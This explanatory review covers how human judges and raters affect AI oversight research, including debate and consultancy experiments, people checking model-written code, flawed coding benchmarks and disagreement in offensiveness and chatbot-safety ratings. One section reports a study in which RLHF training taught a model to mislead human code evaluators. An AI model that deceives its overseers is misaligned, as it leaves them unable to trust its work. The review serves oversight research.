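
### Judges facing a model that is usually right

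Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer from what they already knew. In the first, 192 Prolific participants in the United Kingdom each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then gave a final answer. When the researchers had asked the model the questions directly, it had answered three of each participant's four correctly.

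Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. The half who read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, but the main test found no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made participants more accurate on questions the model had got wrong.

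The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the model had originally chosen the wrong answer but the participant went on to choose the right one. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from information it supplied. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time. Only one participant reported having known the answer already, so the design had largely kept prior knowledge out.

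Participants also took four tests of reasoning at the end of the study. Those who scored higher on numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, were somewhat more accurate. The correlation was 0.25, which means that numeracy accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy correlated more weakly (0.15) with scores on a test of judging whether conclusions follow from premises, and not at all with scores on a set of trick questions or a logic puzzle. The true relationship with numeracy may be stronger, because each participant answered only four questions, and someone whose real accuracy was 71% would often score 50% or 100% by luck.

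Numeracy stopped being a significant predictor of accuracy in models that controlled for other factors. More importantly, those models tested only whether numerate people were more accurate overall, without allowing the effect of reading both arguments to vary with numeracy. The study therefore gives weak evidence that numeracy affects accuracy and no direct evidence about whether it changes the effect of reading both arguments.

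Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed participants for the second study, so they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, all of whom had satisfactorily completed a short trial version. Each earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a stronger model that was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4.

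The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). Among the last 39, who could earn $15 for each right answer and had clearer instructions, the difference disappeared. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

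The pool was highly educated. Of the 116 participants, ten of whom worked without AI help, 88 held a degree, including 48 with a postgraduate degree. Sixteen had professional experience in medicine and ten in law, and three had learned a constructed language. Neither these kinds of experience nor native-level English significantly predicted better answers, but the researchers did not include education in the analysis.

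The check was unlikely to find an effect because few people had any given kind of experience, and that experience would help with only some of the questions. A doctor may know more about surgery but has no advantage on questions about Lojban, and the analysis looked for an advantage across all the questions together. The recorded traits may also be slightly inaccurate, because at least one freelancer delegated the work to somebody else, which the researchers allowed.

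The ten people without AI help averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from the average, was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 among those who saw only the model's answer and 6 among those who also had the list. With 48 questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points.

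A likely reason is that everyone in the main groups saw the same answers and mostly accepted them. Anyone who defers to a model that is right 75% of the time will score close to 75%. Repeating the experiment with a different pool might therefore give almost the same score, but only because the judges contributed so little to it.

The average can also hide opposite effects. If the model's answer brings everyone close to 75%, it helps people who would have scored 50% alone and harms those who would have scored 90%. In a mixed pool these effects could cancel out, which would be consistent with the nearly equal averages. Recchia and colleagues raise the possibility that individual differences substantially change how useful AI assistance is. Only ten people worked alone, and they weren't randomly assigned to do so, so their results can't establish this. But the pattern is a good reason to measure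 judges' unaided accuracy before giving them help.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

Judges in the exam experiment by Bowman and colleagues beat the model, while those in Recchia and colleagues' first study didn't. Recchia and colleagues think that what the participants knew explains part of the difference. Their reanalysis of the exam data suggested that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the assistant. The same pattern appeared in a second set of data from a replication, where conversations averaged 3.6 turns when they ended in a right answer and 5.8 when they ended in a wrong one.

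A little arithmetic shows how much this strategy could achieve. Let k be the share of questions to which a participant knows the answer, and e the share of those questions that the model gets wrong. On every other question the participant accepts the model's answer, so the two score the same. On the questions that the participant knows, he or she corrects the model's errors. The participant therefore beats the model by

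gain over the model = k × e

In the exam experiment, participants working alone scored 57% on questions with four options. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 43%, and guessing added the other 14 points. With the model's help, they scored 9 points above the model's own best score. Keeping the answers they knew and using the model's for the rest would produce that gain if the model was wrong on only about 21% of the questions they knew. It was wrong on 34% of all the questions, so this strategy could account for the whole gain without anyone detecting a mistake in an unfamiliar subject.

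That doesn't prove that it did, because people aren't always right about what they know and the calculation ignores partial knowledge. But it shows why the gain depends on how much the participants know. If the model were still wrong on 21% of the questions that participants knew, people who knew 20% of the answers would beat it by about 4 points, and people who knew 60% would beat it by about 13. A researcher who recruited mostly university graduates for such an experiment could overestimate how much the public would gain.

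Participants' knowledge also has to differ from the model's. Well-read participants add nothing by knowing facts that the model also knows, but a few specialists in neglected subjects could add a lot. Neither group could have helped much on the questions in Recchia and colleagues' first study. An initial score of 55% with two options suggests that participants knew about 10% of the answers. If the model was wrong on a quarter of those, the strategy could have added at most 2.5 percentage points.

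The gain also shrinks as models improve. If the exam participants had used a model that was wrong on only 5% of the questions they knew, they would have beaten it by about 2 points instead of 9. Recchia and colleagues therefore doubt that the exam experiment's result would hold for more capable models. Overseers of such models would have to find errors in answers they could not have produced themselves, and a pool's general knowledge is weak evidence of its ability to do that.

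The explanation doesn't cover the reading task, where right and wrong answers followed conversations of about the same length in both the original data and the replication. Participants could also look at the story themselves, so they didn't have to rely only on the assistant and their own memory. They may have combined what they read with the assistant's answers in a way that the exam didn't allow.

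An experimenter can estimate how much of a gain comes from prior knowledge by asking participants every question before they see the model's answer. The number of questions that participants get right and the model gets wrong, minus an allowance for lucky guesses, shows how much they could add without evaluating the model's answers. Any gain beyond that is better evidence that the protocol helps people judge those answers.

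### Self-reported experience

If skill and knowledge matter, a few questions about participants' experience would be a convenient way to measure them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people on Prolific judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story, and found that manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts towards the side that used them. Participants lived in 35 countries and had an average age of 32. The researchers recorded age group and education but do not report accuracy by either.

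They do report accuracy by experience. Participants rated their experience of judging debates, their experience of taking part in them, their familiarity with detective stories and puzzles, and their familiarity with the style of argument they had just seen. None of the four ratings was associated with higher accuracy. People who said they knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they didn't. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and with four independent measures there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

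Each participant in Liu and colleagues' study judged only one debate, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. A questionnaire rating also doesn't capture what members of a university debate team have practised. The results therefore don't show that the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment were ordinary judges. The results do suggest that asking people about their experience is a poor substitute for testing them on sample questions, which Parrish and colleagues did in their pilot.

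## Judging whether code is correct

A computer can check much of a program by running it, whereas a person has to mark the right answers to a reading test. A test suite is a set of inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program should give. For a program that sorts numbers, one test might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the program returns 1, 2, 3. A program passes if its output is right on every test. The same tests on the same program normally give the same result whoever runs them, so a participant's background can't affect whether a given program passes.

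A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. The sorting program, for example, might crash when the list is empty. A correct program may also be so hard to read that nobody wants to maintain it. Researchers therefore ask people whether code passes its tests, whether it is correct on other inputs too, and whether it is good enough to accept. The make-up of the participant pool can affect how accurately people answer the first two questions, but it can change the answer itself for the third.

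### How well people spot faulty code

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF means training a model on human ratings). The students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, meaning that it passed all the tests for the problem, and they could write and run their own tests. They were right 69% of the time before the researchers trained the model on a reward that imitated human checking, and 54% of the time afterward. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model's training. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study evaluators of varying ability.

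In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Some contractors planted bugs in model-written code, so the researchers knew which bugs it contained, and others reviewed the code. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but AI models caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues consider the reviewers representative of ChatGPT's contractors, so participant skew is not a concern if those contractors are the target population. Specialists might do better, since the reviewers sometimes didn't know particular Python libraries. The main results are for the contractors as one group, so they don't show whether the more experienced ones missed fewer bugs.

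Models have improved greatly since 2024, but people still have trouble finding faults in model-written code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied 86 Python programmers recruited through university mailing lists, Slack channels and contacts at software companies. Their average age was 27, and two-thirds were professional developers. They judged assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's output has some required property. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

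One of the programs returns the items that two lists share, without repeats. An incorrect assertion about it raises an error on some correct outputs when the first list contains duplicates. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the mistake, so a majority vote would have approved it, although anyone can run it on such a list and see it fail.

Accuracy in such a study also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect assertions. The same participants would be accurate about 61% of the time if half the assertions were correct, and about 71% if nine in ten were. A difference in accuracy between two studies may therefore come from their assertions rather than their participants.

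Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote Python code. The code was either correct, defective in a way the available checks missed, or visibly failing the checks. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. A visible failure makes faulty code much easier to recognize, so skill probably matters more when every check passes. The researchers also examined how these patterns varied with programming experience, though a sample of 36 allows only a rough comparison.

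### Experience and the benefit of help

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Their test could have missed moderate differences, since each person judged at most ten assertions and most had between one and ten years of experience. The test also looked at overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers made better use of the written explanations that came with most of the assertions. On average, the explanations didn't improve accuracy.

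Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. They asked 30 students to repair faulty programs written by a model. Eleven were experts who could solve the hard problems on a practice website, and six of these had won medals in national or international programming contests. The other 19 could solve medium-level problems but seldom hard ones. The AI assistance was a version of the program divided into simpler pieces, with a description of each. A repair counted as successful only if the program then passed every test.

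| Group | Repaired without help | Repaired with help | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 33.3 | 4.0 |

Experts repaired almost 27 percentage points more of the programs than non-experts, but the help raised both groups' success rates by the same amount. By the bias formulas, a pool with too many experts would overstate how many programs people can repair but correctly estimate how much the help adds. However, the odds of success (last column) rose more for experts, because the same gain in points raises the odds more when the starting rate is closer to 100%.

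The equal gains are also uncertain because the researchers used only 30 problems. The percentages correspond to 17, 27, 9 and 19 successes out of 30. If those four results are independent, the true difference between the groups' gains could be roughly 30 points in either direction. The experiment gives no sign that expertise changes the size of the effect, but it can't rule out a large difference.

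*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) did find a difference between novices and experienced programmers. Participants debugged programs in the programming language Eiffel, with or without a language model. Novices solved clearly more problems with the model, while experienced programmers did better without it, though by a smaller margin. Researchers who recruited only students could therefore conclude that the model helps, while those who recruited only professionals could conclude that it harms. The results were less clear for experience with Eiffel itself, but people who knew the language well may have benefited most from the model. "Experience" is therefore too vague a moderator, because years of programming and knowledge of the specific language may have opposite effects.

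The two experiments may disagree because they offered different kinds of help. Dividing a program into pieces makes it easier to read without suggesting a conclusion, whereas a model's proposed fix may lead an expert away from a better one. None of these studies tested both kinds of help on the same programmers. They also compared participants by skill and experience, so they don't show whether age, gender or formal education makes a difference.

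### When the tests are wrong

People write most test suites, and they make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a description of each problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The fix must pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

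OpenAI had built the collection by asking three experts to review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the flawed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that only 5–10% of the remaining problems were flawed. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Since these problems were hard for a strong model, the rate in the whole collection is probably lower. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the collection's 500 problems would be flawed.

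In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read the types that programmers had declared for their data. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so a working fix with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked whether three had been fixed.

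Whether such flaws distort a comparison between groups depends on what the groups write. Let a be the share of a group's fixes that are really correct, u the share of those correct fixes that pass the tests, and v the share of incorrect fixes that pass. Then

pass rate = a·u + (1 − a)·v

If u and v are the same for every group, the tests have the same error rates for everyone, and every measured difference in a is the true difference multiplied by u − v. The problem arises when one group more often writes correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject.

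Suppose regular contributors to a project and outside programmers each fix 80% of its bugs correctly, but the tests reject any fix that doesn't use the names they expect. Contributors know the project's habits, so 90% of their correct fixes use those names, compared with 50% for outsiders. If no incorrect fix passes, contributors score 72% and outsiders 40%, although they are equally able. If help had raised the share of bugs that each group fixed correctly from 60% to 80%, the measured gains would be 18 points for contributors and 10 for outsiders. Familiarity with the project would appear to moderate the effect of the help, when it only changed how often correct fixes passed.

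AI models already differ in this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its auditors had considered almost impossible. For one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A person who had worked on the project would have the same advantage.

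Tests can also be too lenient. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that test suites built mainly from model-generated data often miss bugs in code written by people, much more often than in code written by models. This makes v in the formula higher for people. An experiment that used such tests to compare human repairs with a model's would make the human repairs look better than they were.

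When participants judge code instead of writing it, they all see the same program. A flawed test of that program therefore has the same effect as a faulty answer key in a reading test, and the best judges lose the most marks.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, then examined that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either by guessing unstated requirements or because the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

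Even the number of tasks judged broken depends somewhat on who audits them. AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4%), while engineers, with five assigned to each task, marked 249 (34.1%). The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Auditors have to decide which requirements a programmer could reasonably infer from the description, and competent people can disagree about that.

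### Whether a project would accept the code

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.)

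Some of the rejected changes had bugs or broke other parts of the code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Two maintainers may both understand such a change and still disagree about whether to accept it. One might accept a clumsy fix and tidy it later, while another might refuse it because every clumsy fix makes the next one harder. Maintainers can also differ in how much risk they tolerate. The maintainer of a small tool may accept a change after a quick look, but someone who maintains a library that thousands of other programs depend on may want to rule out rare failures first. Deciding whether to accept code is therefore partly a checkable task and partly a value judgment, and the choice of reviewers can change the verdict even when they all agree about what the code does.

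METR measured this inconsistency by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 points below the test results on average, down from a gap of 35 points.

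The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would adjust the model's 34% to between 62% and 42%. METR states that its margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The reviewers also lacked their usual automatic checks and were looking at old problems, so some of the rejections may reflect the artificial setting.

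The gap between tests and acceptance was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between the smallest and largest gaps is too big to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a large gap could come from a strict maintainer, a strict project or a harder set of changes. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the changes between them. Several maintainers of one project would have to review the same changes to separate personal standards from the project's.

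Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but it covers only problems that a strong model often failed, and it counts those whose tests could reject a correct fix. METR checked whether the tests had actually rejected correct fixes among particular changes, which happens only when someone writes a correct fix that a flawed test rejects.

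To predict what code a project will accept, a sample of its own maintainers is more useful than a representative sample of all programmers. METR had earlier compared test results with code reviews by its own staff, on 18 tasks. The newer study used maintainers as reviewers, but it also changed the tasks and the number of models, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the choice of reviewers mattered. METR found that models pass the tests about as often on the problems it used as on the full collection. This supports its choice of problems, but it can't show that the four maintainers who answered an unsolicited email are as strict as those who didn't.

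## Ratings of offence and harm

Tests can settle part of a code review, but they can't settle how offensive a comment is. Pei and Jurgens included two rating tasks in POPQUORN as well as the reading task, which has an answer key, so their data show how people's backgrounds affect results on both kinds of task.

In the first task, 262 people each rated 50 comments from the discussion website Reddit, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The 1,500 comments came from Ruddit, a dataset that already had an offensiveness score for each one. Pei and Jurgens expected raters' backgrounds to matter most for borderline comments, so they took most of the comments from the middle of the score range. In the second task, 506 other people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails, also from 1 to 5. Executives at the energy company Enron had written 1,372 of the emails, and the rest were more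 polite versions written by other participants.

### How closely raters agree

Researchers often summarise agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the dataset, regardless of item. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so a 2 and a 4 disagree by 4. Alpha is 1 if all raters agree on every item, and about 0 if ratings of the same item are no closer on average than ratings of different items.

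Alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness. For offensiveness, this means that two ratings of the same comment disagreed 71% as much as two ratings chosen at random. In a reading task, so much disagreement would mean that many answers were wrong. Here it could come from careless ratings or from careful people with different standards, and alpha doesn't distinguish between them.

The average rating can be fairly stable even when individuals disagree this much. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). For nine ratings, about the number each comment received, this gives 0.79. Another nine people from the same pool would probably rank the comments similarly, but people from a different pool might not.

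### Which groups gave higher ratings

Pei and Jurgens used the same kind of regression as for the reading task. The figures are differences in points on the five-point scale.

| Trait | Group | Reference group | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Black | Asian | +0.184 | +0.192 |
| Race | Hispanic | Asian | −0.405 | +0.057 (not significant) |
| Race | White | Asian | −0.104 | +0.060 |
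| Gender | Women | Men | −0.022 (not significant) | −0.042 |
| Gender | Non-binary | Men | −0.235 | −0.048 (not significant) |
| Age | 25–29 | 18–25 | −0.185 | +0.291 |
| Age | 60–64 | 18–25 | +0.309 | +0.249 |
| Education | College degree | High school | −0.015 (not significant) | −0.145 |
| Education | Graduate degree | High school | +0.052 (not significant) | −0.135 |

Black participants rated the comments as more offensive and the emails as more polite than Asian participants did. A habit of choosing higher numbers could explain both results, but general strictness can't, because a strict rater would find the emails less polite. Pei and Jurgens favour a cultural explanation for the politeness ratings, citing research on how different groups understand politeness.

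The standard errors are probably too small, as in the reading task, and the problem is worse here because each person gave 50 ratings instead of about ten answers. If the correlation between one person's ratings were only 0.1, after allowing for differences between the comments, the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times as large. The gap between Black and Asian participants in the offensiveness task would then no longer be significant, and the gap between Hispanic and Asian participants would be barely significant. With a correlation of 0.2, neither gap would be significant, but the education gaps in the politeness task still would be.

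Pei and Jurgens also averaged each racial group's ratings of each comment and compared these averages with the original Ruddit scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants but about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the Ruddit scores mostly reflect the views of White raters.

The gap could also come from the number of ratings per group. In a pool that matches the United States population, a comment with nine ratings has about six from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Even if all groups held the same views and a single rating had a reliability of 0.29 in each, a single rating would correlate only about 0.42 with the Ruddit scores when the average of six correlated 0.66. A researcher would need to compare equal numbers of ratings from each group to show whose views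 the scores reflect.

### Comparing the ratings with the reading scores

In POPQUORN, people with graduate degrees scored higher on reading. Education also predicted politeness ratings, but it didn't significantly predict offensiveness ratings. These results don't show a simple pattern in which people's backgrounds matter more for value judgments than for reading.

The gaps in the offensiveness task weren't clearly larger either. The largest racial gap, between Black and Hispanic participants, was 0.589 points, or 15% of the scale's four-point range. The largest racial gap was also 15% of the possible range in the reading task, and 5% in the politeness task. This comparison is crude, because scores may be more spread out in one task than another, but it gives no reason to think value judgments divide groups more than reading does.

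Recruiting more Hispanic participants could lower average accuracy in a reading study, but in an offensiveness study it could lower the score the researcher records for each comment.

The likely size of the change follows from the bias formula. Suppose that Black participants take 20% of the places in a pool from Hispanic participants, and everything else stays the same. The average rating rises by

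0.2 × (0.184 + 0.405) ≈ 0.12 points

If the researcher calls a comment offensive when its average rating is at least 3, a rise of 0.12 changes the label only for comments that started between 2.88 and 3. A comment at 2.95, for example, rises to 3.07 and becomes offensive. About 3% of comments would fall in that range if they were spread evenly over the scale, but the share would be higher in a dataset that deliberately included many borderline comments.

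For any one comment, chance matters more than this shift. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of nine ratings has a standard error of 0.33, nearly three times the 0.12 shift. But chance raises the averages of some comments and lowers others, while a skewed pool shifts them all in the same direction. If the average ratings of 10,000 comments were spread evenly across the scale, the shift would move about 300 of them from inoffensive to offensive.

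### When the difference depends on the content

The calculation assumes that the gap between groups is the same for every comment, but studies of toxic language suggest that it varies. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans on MTurk to rate the same 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English, a dialect that automated filters often misclassify as toxic. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including what the researchers call racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

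People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative people (−0.37). Women rated the posts as somewhat more offensive than men did. Black participants gave an average rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants 3.59. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between people's average ratings of these posts, and political leaning for 14%. The gap between Black and white participants accounts for only about 1%.

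The pattern reversed for posts in African American English, which more conservative participants and those who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to rate as toxic. Conservatives also gave higher toxicity ratings to posts with swear words. Ratings from a pool with too few conservatives would therefore overstate how offensive the public finds anti-Black posts and understate how offensive it finds the other two types. In a dataset that mixes all three, these errors could cancel out, so the overall average would look right even though the scores for each type were wrong.

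Fifteen posts are very few, so Sap and colleagues ran a second study with 571 posts and 173 participants. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but neither race nor political leaning significantly predicted those ratings. The second study had fewer people than the first and measured each attitude with a single question, so it could have missed moderate differences.

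Developers use labels like these to train automated filters, so skewed labels matter beyond the study they were collected for. Sap and colleagues tested PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts agreed more closely with the ratings of people who scored high on a measure of racist beliefs than with the ratings of people who scored low.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also found political differences in their study of misogynistic tweets, but right-leaning workers were, unexpectedly, the ones who labelled more tweets as hate speech. The 109 American workers first gave yes-or-no labels, and right-leaning workers labelled 42% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 29% for left-leaning workers. Left-leaning workers agreed with the researchers' own labels 70% of the time, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for those in the centre. When workers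 had to choose a type of hate speech or "not hate speech", right-leaning workers labelled 68% of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers 45%.

Right-leaning workers may have had a lower threshold for calling a tweet hate speech against women, but careless answers could produce the same pattern. In the first stage, which had two options, a worker clicking at random would label half the tweets as hate speech. In the second stage, five of the six options were kinds of hate speech, so the share would be 83%. If more of the right-leaning workers were clicking at random, their share of tweets labelled hate speech would be higher in both stages and would rise more between them, which is what happened. The researchers excluded nine workers who failed attention checks, but two checks can't catch every careless worker.

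### Judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe

Ratings of offensive posts are only a partial guide to AI oversight, where people judge a model's replies to users. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited them to balance race and age group, then removed 19 whose work looked careless, for example because they finished too quickly.

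Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers counted a rating of a conversation as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any question. A third of all ratings were "unsafe", about 60% were "safe", and the rest were "unsure".

In-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for such ratings, labelled the same conversations. They disagreed with the majority of the other raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. In the offensiveness example, by comparison, 3% of labels might flip. Choosing between experts and ordinary raters could therefore matter much more than adjusting the racial mix of the ordinary raters.

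The two figures aren't directly comparable, however. Aroyo and colleagues sampled evenly from conversations labelled safe and unsafe, and many were contentious. A majority rule also hides concern among a minority, since a conversation that 40% of raters consider unsafe counts as safe. And some of the disagreement may be about the company's policy, which the experts know better, rather than about what counts as harm.

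Few studies have so many raters per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use three to five. With so few, chance often decides a contested label. If 40% of a population would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen people would do so 32% of the time. If a skewed pool raised the share to 45%, a majority would do so 41% of the time. A researcher who got a different label from a second panel of five could easily attribute a chance difference to the panel's make-up.

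Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic traits influence safety ratings more than others. They also found that the most cohesive group depends on the measure of agreement, with Latino raters agreeing with one another most on one measure and White raters on two others. Like Pei and Jurgens, they treat such differences as diversity to preserve instead of errors to remove, though they acknowledge that sincere disagreement is hard to tell from mistakes and poor task design.

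Differences between countries are less well understood. The other part of the DICES dataset has 990 conversations rated by people in India and the United States, but Aroyo and colleagues mainly analyse the American part. *PluriHarms* (2026), a newer dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, covers only American raters and English prompts. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an older study in which people from 50 countries rated hateful comments. Average ratings differed significantly between countries, but individuals differed more than countries did.

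### Poor predictors of individuals

If individuals within a country differ so much, knowing someone's country does little to predict how they will rate a comment. The same seems to be true of other demographic traits. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, note that attempts to predict people's labels from their demographics have had mixed results. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, warn in their title of an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

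Evidence on gender is especially inconsistent. Women and men gave almost the same offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, but women rated the anti-Black posts higher in the first study by Sap and colleagues. In the study of misogynistic tweets, gender made no significant difference to agreement with the expert labels. In the same study, women gave more "hate speech" labels than men in the first stage (42% against 31%) but not significantly more in the second. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a German study in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 statements about women consistently, particularly the extremely misogynistic ones.

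These results are a good reason not to assume that a pool with the wrong gender balance is biased. But poor prediction of individuals doesn't by itself show that the pool's make-up is unimportant. Suppose two groups are equally large, their average ratings differ by d points, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of s. Then

share of variation explained by group = (d²/4) / (s² + d²/4)

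The largest racial gap in the offensiveness task is 0.59 points. Since ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, group membership explains only about 6% of the variation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group only about 64% of the time. Yet a pool drawn entirely from the first group would still rate 0.59 points higher on average than a pool drawn entirely from the second, because averaging many ratings largely cancels individual differences but not the difference between groups.

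Demographics predict ratings only weakly, which limits what demographic matching can achieve. Other traits may matter more, as they did in the comparison of online panels and as racist beliefs did in the first study by Sap and colleagues. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which suggests that raters differ in persistent ways that are worth measuring.

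It may be easier to predict which items people will disagree about than how each person will rate them. Homayounirad and colleagues used labels from four people who had judged which values, such as personal security, lay behind various arguments. Models that predicted each person's labels and inferred disagreement from those predictions reached an average F1 score of at most 0.36, worse than random guessing (0.51). Models trained directly to detect disagreement reached up to 0.80, though they also had extra training examples. The result is tentative because there were only four raters, all from a Western background. If it holds more widely, researchers could identify contested items in advance and recruit a broader pool for them.

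### Ratings that are not stable opinions

All this assumes that people have opinions for a rating to record, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, including a landmark study in which people's answers to the same political questions often changed almost at random over time. Someone with no view may still answer to be cooperative, and someone who hasn't considered the question may make up a view on the spot, influenced by the wording.

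The clearest evidence that ratings can be unstable comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference. They selected the cases for their large differences, so the 44 cases don't show how common such instability is.

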